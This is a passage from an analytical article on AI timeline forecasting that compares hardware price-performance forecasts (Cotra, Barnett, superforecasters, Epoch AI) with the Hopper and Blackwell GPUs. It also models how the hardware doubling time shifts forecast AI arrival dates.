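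The estimate of r is less certain than the fit suggests. When research spending grows steadily, the data can't show whether prices fall because of the research or just with time, as Sahal showed for production. Dividing by a small growth rate such as 5% also produces a large exponent, as it did for milk. If some hardware progress would happen anyway, a research boom will speed it up by less than Davidson's model predicts. Despite the boom, the price of AI computing has fallen only slightly faster since 2023 than before. This is weak evidence against his model, because new research takes years to reach products.

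### Epoch AI's two models

In its 2023 Direct Approach model, Epoch AI treated hardware as a probability distribution. It used scaling laws, which describe how an AI's predictions improve with training, to estimate the computation required for an AI whose scientific papers an expert couldn't tell from a person's.

To project hardware, Epoch AI multiplied a forecast of the speed of top GPUs by a gain from specialisation, such as smaller number formats and better use of memory. Its distribution implies that specialisation adds a median of 26% a year, with an 80% range of 10% to 78%, up to a total gain of 250-fold. It held the price of a GPU at $5,000. An H100 costs far more, but the lower price makes the starting point match the 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar that AI companies got from their chips in 2023. Bio Anchors had forecast that figure for 2025.

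In this model, owners keep their GPUs longer when progress slows. If speeds improve 30% a year, they replace a GPU after three years, but if progress stops, they keep it for 12. Using each GPU four times as long would eventually quadruple FLOP per dollar, even though GPUs had stopped improving. This makes a hardware slowdown less damaging, and few other models allow for it.

The Direct Approach gives a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030, but its 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI presented these figures as an extrapolation of trends, not as its considered view.

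Its GATE model of 2025 is closer to Davidson's. GATE calculates how much companies invest in chips and research, and expanding too quickly raises their costs, so the model has no fixed doubling time for hardware. With its median settings, it predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

### From price to supply

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar correctly estimates how much computing a buyer can get when the buyer is small. An AI company that wants 0.01% of the world's chips can buy them at the going price, but one that wants 20% will mostly push prices up, because factories take years to build. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of the world's computing used in the largest training run could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but he expected that only 10- to 100-fold growth would remain possible by 2030. He therefore forecast the share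 going to one run separately from the world's total spending on computing. He expected that spending to double about every three years, partly because chip factories take time to build.

The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, leaves out dollars altogether. It calculates training computation as

speed per mm² of chip × mm² of chips produced × share used in the run × training time

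For the next three years, the forecast assumed that speed per mm² would grow 1.35-fold a year, chip production 1.65-fold and the share 1.5-fold. Together, these increase training compute 3.3-fold a year for the same training time. Speed per mm² doubles every 2.3 years, close to Cotra's 2.5 years for price, but it accounts for only a quarter of the growth. Most of the rest comes from making more chips and concentrating them among fewer organizations.

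The B200 shows how such a calculation works. About 250,000 wafers a year, with 38 working dies each and two dies per package, give 4.75 million packages. Each package performs 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so together they reach 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. A company that gets a fifth of them and trains for 100 days at 40% of peak speed does about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. The next limit is power, since a rack of 72 packages draws about 130 kilowatts and the whole year's output needs 8.6 gigawatts before cooling. If utilities can supply only half of that, half of the chips will sit idle regardless of their price.

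Profit margins are another reason to forecast supply. If Nvidia accepted a lower margin and halved the price of the B200, FLOP per dollar would double, but TSMC wouldn't make any more chips, and the world would have no more computing than before.

The *AI 2027* figures imply that each year's chips have 2.2 times the total computing power of the previous year's. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the forecast has been slightly too low so far.

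The newer model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, extrapolates a benchmark from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete, to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding. It no longer uses the brain to estimate the required computation. The model takes the amount of available computation from an outside projection, in which growth can slow as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment and energy.

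With median settings, that model puts superhuman coding in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in its predecessor. Most of the change comes from better modeling of how much AI speeds up software research, not from hardware, and software accounts for the majority of progress in most simulations. The model leaves out any speed-up from AI in chip design or manufacturing. Partly to adjust for this, one of its authors manually raises the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%.

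| Model | How hardware enters | Pace assumed or produced | Central AI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Price trend | Doubling every 12 to 18 months | About 2038 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Accelerating price trend | Doubling every 1.2 years, falling to 0.9 | 2029 |
| Bio Anchors, 2020 | Fixed doubling time | 2.5 years | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Outcome of the model | 3.1 years, falling to 0.3 | 2043 |
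| Direct Approach, 2023 | Distribution | GPU trend plus 10% to 78% a year | 2029 |
| GATE, 2025 | Outcome of the model | Varies with investment | 2034 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Chip supply | 3.3-fold a year for the largest run | 2027–28 (coding) |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Outside projection of computation | Growth slows at supply limits | 2032 (coding) |

Supply forecasts suit dates only a few years away, because the factories and power stations that will matter by then are already under construction or planned. For the 2040s, a forecaster still needs a long-run trend in technology or price. Money also matters in the short run. At $35,000 each, one year's supply of B200s costs about $166 billion, and chip makers will expand only if they expect buyers to keep paying that much.

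## How did the GPU forecasts of around 2020 fare against Hopper and Blackwell?

In Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, though the evidence in 2020 supported anything from about 1.5 to 5 years. One critic expected three to four years, and forecasts from a panel of experienced forecasters later implied 4.1. Nvidia has since sold two new generations of AI chips in large numbers, Hopper from 2022 and Blackwell from late 2024. Cotra's rate has held up best overall, although the 4.1-year forecast fits better on one reasonable measure. Her starting price was much further off than her rate.

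### What the forecasters expected

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reported that, at recent rates, computing on GPUs would become ten times cheaper in about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add", which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. The fastest trend probably includes a one-time gain from tensor cores, circuits built for such steps that Nvidia introduced in 2017. AI Impacts' earlier *Recent trend in the cost of computing* estimated that a tenfold fall would take 10 to 16 years, compared with four years over the previous quarter century.

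Cotra knew that price-performance had doubled only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. She thought this slower trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't want to assume that the slower trend would continue for the next five decades. An adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a large improvement on the V100. She expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a sixfold gain within five to ten years, with a factor of three from devoting less of the chip to moving data and a factor of two from replacing 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. Cotra wrote that she had not read any of the industry's detailed technical forecasts of hardware costs.

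In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett argued that a price halving time of 2.5 years was too short. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He gave only a 20% chance that progress would speed up over the next 20 years and then keep that pace for another 30. He cited the end of Dennard scaling, the slowdown in the TOP500, and a halving time of 3.5 years that the research organisation Median Group had measured over the previous decade. He considered the A100 a particularly weak reason for optimism. One commenter replied that the price of AI computing could fall faster than that of computing in general, perhaps for ten years, because of specialised chips, better networking and smaller number formats.

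The panel's forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them forecast the lowest retail price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted the median answers into 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, with the price of computation halving every 4.1 years from then to 2050.

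The teams expecting slow progress cited physical limits, the slowdown since 2010 and the risk of a war over Taiwan. Those expecting faster progress cited optical and quantum computing, or a return to the older trend. Some of the pessimism was a mistake. In one team, five of eight forecasters used faulty data, and many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, they predicted future prices higher than those already available.

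Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, from 2022, measured the past trend, which was itself in dispute. It covered 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. For the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, it was 2.95 years. Epoch AI also objected that the fastest AI Impacts trend rested on only nine GPUs. It listed the Median Group's 2018 estimate for GPUs as 1.5 years and noted that the group had since corrected errors in that estimate.

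| Source | Doubling time (years) | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit | 5.1 | 2.0 times |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit | 3.0 | 3.2 times |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit fused | 1.5 | 10 times |
| Cotra | 2.5 | 4.0 times |
| Barnett | 3 to 4 | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
| Tournament superforecasters | 4.1 | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.5 | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used for machine learning | 2.1 | 5.3 times |

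AI Impacts and Epoch AI measured trends rather than making forecasts, so for them the last column shows the result of extending those trends.

Epoch AI made one forecast of its own, about GPU speed. *Predicting GPU Performance* assumed that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, and forecast that GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card from 2025, does about 1.05 × 10^14, so GPUs reached the bottom of that range two years before the earliest date. A B200's tensor cores do about 1.1 × 10^15, which is above the top of the range, but in a shortened format that Nvidia sells as a substitute for 32-bit. In a reply to a reader, the researchers explained that they had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

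### What buyers got for their money

The best record of the outcome is Epoch AI's series on performance per dollar, which covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. Each quarter's figure is the total performance of all the chips sold divided by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars, so a chip that nobody buys doesn't affect the result.

The series compares chips with different number formats by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones gets the same score for both. Halving the bits therefore raises a chip's score only if the speed more than doubles.

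On this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time equals 32% a year, just below the interval. But the interval comes from resampling 12 quarterly figures, and doesn't allow for errors in the prices or for the period containing only one change of generation.

The growth was also uneven. Until mid-2024 it was about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200. At that point, even the tournament's forecast would have looked too optimistic. After Blackwell arrived, performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later.

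Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year, a doubling time of 2.0 years. The fitted trend is steeper, at 49% a year, because the flat period came first and the jump came near the end.

The average moved partly because the mix of buyers changed. The H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In late 2024 it accounted for a tenth of spending and lowered the average by 8%. By the end of 2025 it was no longer in the table, which raised the average without any improvement in technology.

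### Which price?

Without list prices, Epoch AI uses reported deals and executives' statements to estimate what buyers paid. It holds each chip's price constant over time, except the H100's, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, that drop alone raised the H100's performance per dollar by 25%.

Because the series counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at close to manufacturing cost, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. That advantage would be much smaller if Google charged Nvidia's margins. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 but 11% of the performance. They don't explain the overall rise, though, because growth from start to finish is 46% a year for the Nvidia chips that the table lists separately, compared with 40% for the whole series.

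The forecasts used different prices. Cotra started from the hourly cost of renting a GPU, while the tournament asked for the retail price at launch. Cotra later said that big companies pay a third to a half of the rental price she had used. That two- to threefold difference is as large as the entire price-performance gain the tournament expected in five years.

Price estimates for the newest chips also differ widely. Epoch AI's figures imply about $43,000 for the GPU in Nvidia's GB300, the second version of Blackwell. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* gives $55,000 as its highest price, apparently for the closely related B300. The paper had to estimate that figure from the price of a server, and it found no usable price for a third of the 102 GPUs it studied.

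All these comparisons use peak speeds. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball warned in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that comparing Hopper with Blackwell was not as simple as Nvidia suggested, and they included the unreliability of the new racks in their analysis. Frequent failures reduce a rack's performance per dollar below what its data sheet implies.

### The same sum at 16 bits

Much of the advertised progress came from smaller number formats, so it helps to repeat the calculation with the format fixed. The Next Platform put the V100 at $11,500 in December 2017 and the A100 at about $10,000 in 2020. The other prices in the table are derived from Epoch AI's series, and all are in 2025 dollars. GB200 and GB300 each refer to one GPU package from those systems. The speeds exclude any gain from skipping zeros.

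| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | $15,000 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | $12,600 | 25 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | $32,500 | 30 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | $38,000 | 66 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | $43,000 | 58 |

The A100 was a threefold improvement on the V100, as Cotra's adviser had suggested. But Barnett was right that one good generation is weak evidence about the next. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but cost 2.6 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only about 20%. Most of the gain went to Nvidia, which was selling during a shortage.

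Buyers got most of the gain from Blackwell. Nvidia put two large dies in each package but raised the price by only 17%, which it could afford because the dies account for so little of the price. None of the forecasters tried to predict profit margins, although margins largely determined which generation's price-performance looked good.

The GB300 costs more than the GB200 and is no faster at 16 bits, so it has worse price-performance on this measure. It improves on the GB200 at 4 bits, where it is 1.5 times as fast. The GB300 is the case where a smaller format still scores higher after Epoch AI's adjustment for bits, because it does three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. If the GB300 is counted at its 16-bit speed and the other chips are left unchanged, the series rises 2.1-fold rather than 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025, and the doubling time is 2.6 years rather than 2.0.

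The full effect of number formats is much larger. Counting every operation equally, operations per dollar rose 14-fold in about five years between the A100 at 16 bits and the GB300 at 4 bits. Faster or cheaper 16-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of 2.3, and shorter numbers account for the other factor of six. Previous generations had also gained from shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that speed in a given format doubled every 2.3 years, and that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores gave a further tenfold gain.

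Fixed-format progress looks faster over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that 16-bit performance per dollar rose 41% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 2.0 years, compared with 30% a year in earlier work by Epoch AI. The study concentrates on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while Epoch AI included many less common devices and analysed tensor cores separately. The study also uses 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, so its trend includes the one-time gains from 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores.

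The same study found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. For a chatbot whose speed depends on how fast it can read parameters from memory, the price of useful work may have fallen far more slowly than any of these FLOP/s figures suggest.

Performance per dollar for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without tensor cores, rose by little more than a third in the four and a half years between the A100 and the GB200. The A100 does 19.5 trillion FLOP/s and the GPU in a GB200 about 80 trillion, but the newer GPU also costs much more. These chips improved more slowly than even AI Impacts' slowest trend, in which computing becomes ten times cheaper in 17 years.

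### Which forecast came closest?

In the table, "bit-adjusted" means Epoch AI's measure, operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number.

| Comparison | Doubling time (years) | Closest forecast or trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold 2023–25, fitted trend | 1.7 | AI Impacts, 16-bit fused |
| Chips sold 2023–25, start to finish | 2.0 | Epoch AI, GPUs used for machine learning |
| The same, with the GB300 at 16 bits | 2.6 | Cotra; Epoch AI, all GPUs |
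| P100 to GB300, bit-adjusted | 1.7 | AI Impacts, 16-bit fused |
| V100 to GB300, 16-bit | 2.7 | Cotra; Epoch AI, all GPUs |
| A100 to GB300, bit-adjusted | 2.7 | Cotra; Epoch AI, all GPUs |
| A100 at 16 bits to GB300 at 8 bits | 2.2 | Epoch AI, GPUs used for machine learning |
| A100 to GB300, 16-bit | 4.1 | Tournament superforecasters |

The A100 is a fairer starting point than the P100 for testing forecasts made in 2020, because it came out that year. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold in the nine years from the P100 to the GB300, but Cotra already knew about the first four, which included the arrival of tensor cores. In Epoch AI's table, the A100 scores about 0.64 and the GB300 about 2.3, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. That is a 3.6-fold gain in about five years, close to the fourfold gain she expected.

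Her forecast also allowed for the move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which has largely happened. Counting that move, performance per dollar grew 4.7-fold, somewhat faster than she assumed. She was roughly right about the rate and right about one of the reasons for it. The commenter who answered Barnett also correctly predicted that AI chips would do better than computing in general.

Barnett's and the tournament's forecasts look more accurate if only 16-bit operations are compared. On that basis, the doubling time is 3.2 years from the A100 to the GB200, which is within Barnett's range, and 4.1 years from the A100 to the GB300, which matches the tournament's forecast. This may be the fairest way to judge the tournament's forecast because, as Hadshar points out, the tournament's question did not concern formats designed for neural networks. But both forecasts cover decades, and a few years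 can't show whether progress will slow in the 2040s.

The five-year results don't clearly show which forecast was best either. Over that period, Cotra's rate implies a 4.0-fold gain and the tournament's a 2.3-fold gain. If a B300 costs $55,000, the bit-adjusted doubling time since the A100 rises from 2.7 years to about 3.7, and Barnett's forecast is the closest. But The Next Platform thought V100s had sold for nearly $15,000 for a while, and at that price the 16-bit doubling time since the V100 falls from 2.7 years to 2.4.

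### The starting level mattered more than the rate

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She based this on renting a V100 for about $1 an hour and using a third of its peak speed, which works out at 1.5 × 10^17. In 2022 she listed three corrections. The A100, which came out almost immediately after her report, gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. Big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price. Developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed.

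Multiplying 2.5 by 2.5 by 1.5 gives 9.4, so she raised her forecast for 2025 from about 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar and kept the 2.5-year doubling time. At that pace, a factor of 9.4 equals eight years of progress. The disagreement over whether prices halve every 2.5 or 3.5 years matters less, because the two rates differ by a factor of only 1.5 after five years.

A company that buys a GB200's GPU for $38,000 and runs it for three years at half its peak 16-bit speed gets about 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. This leaves out electricity and the rest of the server, and someone renting the chip would get fewer FLOP per dollar. By this measure, her revised forecast was about 20% too high, and her original forecast was too low by a factor of almost eight. Measured against the 2023 level in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, however, her original forecast was only two years too pessimistic.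 If a forecast of FLOP per dollar doesn't state its price basis, it can look right on one basis and be several times too high or too low on another.

The tournament's figure of 7 × 10^17 for 2024 was too low on the ownership basis. An H100 bought for $28,000 that year and used in the same way gives 1.7 × 10^18, or 2.4 times as much. Hadshar found that Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already above the tournament's 90% range, although the forecasters had made their predictions less than a year earlier. The outdated data probably contributed more to the error than the forecasters' views about future chips.

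### Did shortages in 2026 reverse the gains?

Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Epoch AI says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, but a longer series might not show this shortage, since most chips keep a single price throughout.

Undoing Blackwell's gains would take a large price rise. The GB300's price would have to rise by a third to lower its bit-adjusted performance per dollar to the GB200's, and more than double to lower it to the H100's. No published figures show a Blackwell price increase that large.

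Rubin is a more serious concern because, at Bernstein's estimated rack price of $9.1 million, it gives only about 15% more performance per dollar than the GB200 at 4 or 8 bits. On Epoch AI's measure, the GB300 was 32% better than the GB200, so Rubin would be about 13% worse than the GB300. To match the GB300, a Rubin rack would have to sell for about $7.9 million. At 16 bits, Rubin would do much worse.

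Large customers may well pay less than Bernstein's figure. Rubin also brought in only about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October, so the average buyer's price still depended more on Blackwell. If the estimate is right and most spending shifts to Rubin in 2027 at that price, performance per dollar will flatten again, as it did before mid-2024, and the doubling time measured from the A100 will move closer to Barnett's.

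## How much do AI timelines depend on the hardware doubling time?

How much hardware affects an AI forecast depends on how fast the other inputs are growing. In Bio Anchors, where hardware, spending and algorithms all grow at similar rates, changing the price halving time from 1.7 to 4.1 years delays the forecast date by about ten years. Those are roughly the fastest and slowest rates measured or forecast for AI chips since 2020. At the recent pace of spending and algorithmic progress, the same change delays it by little more than a year, though hardware becomes important again if spending stops growing.

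### A formula for the wait

Effective compute is FLOP per dollar, multiplied by the dollars spent on training and by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose these three double every h, s and a years. In one year, hardware then contributes 1/h doublings of effective compute, spending 1/s and algorithms 1/a. Because the quantities multiply, their doublings add up. If an AI needs N more doublings of effective compute than developers have now, the wait in years is

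T = N / (1/h + 1/s + 1/a)

Differentiating with respect to h gives the delay for each extra year of hardware doubling time:

dT/dh = T² / (N × h²)

Increasing the hardware doubling time, h, by 1% lengthens the wait by 1% times hardware's share of all the doublings. If hardware provides a third of the doublings, a 10% longer hardware doubling time adds about 3% to the wait.

Setting N = 40 gives a trillion-fold increase, roughly what Bio Anchors estimated transformative AI would need over the largest training runs of 2020. In the slow case below, spending and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years. In the fast case, algorithmic efficiency triples every year and spending grows 2.5-fold a year. Both of the fast-case rates are close to recent estimates.

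| Hardware doubling time | Wait, slow case (years) | Wait, fast case (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 28.8 | 11.4 |
| 2.5 years | 33.3 | 12.1 |
| 4.1 years | 38.3 | 12.7 |
| No improvement | 50.0 | 13.8 |

At a doubling time of 2.5 years, hardware provides a third of the growth in the slow case but 12% in the fast one. Lengthening the doubling time by a year therefore adds 4.4 years to the wait in the slow case and about seven months in the fast one. Even if chips never got cheaper, the wait in the fast case would be less than two years longer.

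The delay is also proportional to N, so an error in the hardware forecast shifts the timeline by fewer years when fewer doublings remain. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimates that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, or 13.3 doublings. Changing the hardware doubling time from 1.7 to 4.1 years lengthens the time needed for these doublings from 9.6 to 12.7 years in the slow case, but only from 3.8 to 4.2 years in the fast case.

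The formula treats the three doubling times as independent, but they aren't entirely independent. In a chip shortage, for example, sellers raise prices, so FLOP per dollar falls and spending rises while the number of chips stays the same. A forecaster who takes spending growth from one source and price trends from another can count the same boom twice.

### When spending stops growing

Spending on a training run can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because it would soon exceed what any company or government could pay. Suppose it stops after M doublings, before the AI arrives. Spending has then contributed all it can, and hardware and algorithms have to supply the rest:

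T = (N − M) / (1/h + 1/a)

With M = 7, spending rises 128-fold, for example from $5 billion to $640 billion. In the fast case this takes just over five years.

| Assumptions, with N = 40 | Wait if h = 1.7 (years) | Wait if h = 4.1 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow case | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Slow case, spending capped | 33.4 | 51.3 |
| Fast case | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Fast case, spending capped | 15.2 | 18.0 |
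| Fast case, spending capped, algorithms slow with compute | 23.5 | 56.7 |

Capping spending roughly doubles the effect of the hardware doubling time in both cases. The last row adds the assumption that researchers find many better algorithms by running experiments, which need computation.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the consequences. They assume that the level of algorithms, A, improves according to

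dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the computation used for experiments, β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes the return to more experiments. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If companies expand experiments and training together, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of algorithms.

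Hardware then affects the date both directly and through algorithmic progress, and after spending levels off it is the only source of growth. In the last row of the table, algorithms improve threefold a year while spending is growing and hardware doubles every 2.5 years. Under other conditions, the rate of algorithmic progress changes in proportion to the growth rate of compute. The hardware doubling time then shifts the date by 33 years, even though the forecast starts from the same fast growth.

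The assumption is extreme because it gives no role to the number or quality of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues note that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms without more chips. In a variant that includes labour, the slowdown depends on how much labour contributes and how fast it grows. The model implies that if algorithms stay the same, the length of task a language model can complete should rise with training compute along a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The team tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which training compute varies but the algorithms don't, and which should therefore share the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, but the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the team doesn't consider the result decisive.

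The model was also run on a scenario in which spending follows OpenAI's own plans, with growth slowing after about 2028, and hardware progress continues at its 2018–25 rate. In this scenario, AI that completes month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Spending may slow well before it reaches a hard limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using the result, partly because investors want to see returns before they commit more. OpenAI's stock of computing, worth over $15 billion, had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but longer lead times would push it to about 2035. With that delay, spending would grow about 50%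 a year on average. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, the 40 doublings would take 14.4 years with a hardware doubling time of 1.7 years, and 16.4 years with a doubling time of 4.1 years.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic about the next few years, arguing that investment, chips and energy can feasibly keep growing to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break. The two analyses differ mainly in when spending slows, so neither gives much reason to expect hardware prices to be the main factor in when an AI arrives, if it arrives this decade.

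### Rerunning Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors is close to the slow case with a spending cap. The table changes only the price halving time in the simplified version of Bio Anchors that gave 2050 for a training requirement of 10^36 FLOP. Spending reaches its cap of 1% of US GDP in about 2042, then grows 3% a year with the economy. The middle column uses Cotra's assumption about algorithms, while the last column uses a threefold improvement each year since 2020.

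| Price halving time from 2025 | Date with Cotra's algorithms | Date with faster algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 2046 | 2034 |
| 2.5 years | 2050 | 2034 |
| 4.1 years | 2056 | 2035 |
| No further fall in price | 2073 | 2036 |

Under Cotra's assumptions about algorithms, her later 9.4-fold correction to the starting price brings the 2050 date forward by almost four years, nearly as much as shortening the halving time from 2.5 to 1.7 years. With faster algorithmic progress, the compute requirement is met before spending reaches its cap, and the date varies by little more than a year across the whole range of hardware forecasts.

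These dates leave out most of the uncertainty in Bio Anchors, whose full model spreads its probability over compute requirements from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Hadshar ran the full model with the superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament but kept Cotra's distribution of requirements.

| Inputs | Chance of enough compute by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median date |
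|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Most of the 40-year shift in timelines came from inputs other than the hardware forecasts, and Hadshar found that spending was the largest single driver. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, with the cost doubling every 8.4 years, which gives about $300 million in 2050. The simplified Bio Anchors figure for that year is $510 billion, or 1,700 times as much. Their hardware forecasts imply 6 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar in 2050, about a seventh of Cotra's original figure. The lower spending forecast therefore removes almost 11 doublings of training compute by 2050, while the lower hardware forecast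 removes fewer than three.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress. Their forecasts imply that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's estimate of 2 to 3.5 years. They were asked about image recognition, where Cotra expected faster progress than for transformative AI, but adjusting for this didn't change the results much.

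The rerun doesn't represent what the superforecasters believed. It gives about a 35% chance of enough compute by 2070, but their median probability of transformative AI by that year was 3.75% in a separate survey. Most of them probably rejected the model's assumptions, so replacing its hardware inputs could not have reconciled their forecasts with Cotra's.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reran Cotra's model and moved the median earlier, from about 2052 to 2036. He thought Cotra was too optimistic about hardware and lengthened its doubling time from 2.5 to 2.8 years, but this did little to offset his other changes. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, lowered the computation the AI needs relative to the brain, and gave less weight to the hypothesis based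 on animal evolution.

Hobbhahn later withdrew the hardware adjustment, the only one of his changes that had made the date later. He had based it on trends in 32-bit arithmetic, but concluded that progress was faster once he counted tensor cores and smaller number formats. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, affordable computation doesn't come very close to the evolution requirement, about 10^41 FLOP, by 2100 under the conservative assumptions in Cotra's own sensitivity analysis. Matthew Barnett raised this because Holden Karnofsky had argued that people would probably be able to afford even very high requirements this century. That claim depends heavily on the long-run price of computing, because larger requirements need more doublings in hardware price-performance after spending reaches its cap.

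### Where Bio Anchors went wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's inputs with the growth since 2020 and finds that she was close on hardware prices and spending. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%, or threefold. By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Measured in doublings, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference. Most of the rest came from companies training for longer, which the forecasts had left out.

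Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early neural network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers can improve a well-defined benchmark faster than a general ability. A halving time of 16 months equals growth of 68% a year, so her adjustment explains about a third of the error, and the other two thirds came from the study's figure. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, while the frontier had much more room for progress.

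The model was most wrong about this input, which Cotra had said she had researched least. Her doubts were not a reliable guide to its errors, though, because she considered the hardware forecast the least robust, and it turned out fairly well.

Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model. Based on Epoch AI's measurements, Crox raised the model's growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. That change alone moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so this implied a final requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. With both changes, the forecast date was late 2028, and it averaged about 2030 across aggressive,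 central and conservative scenarios.

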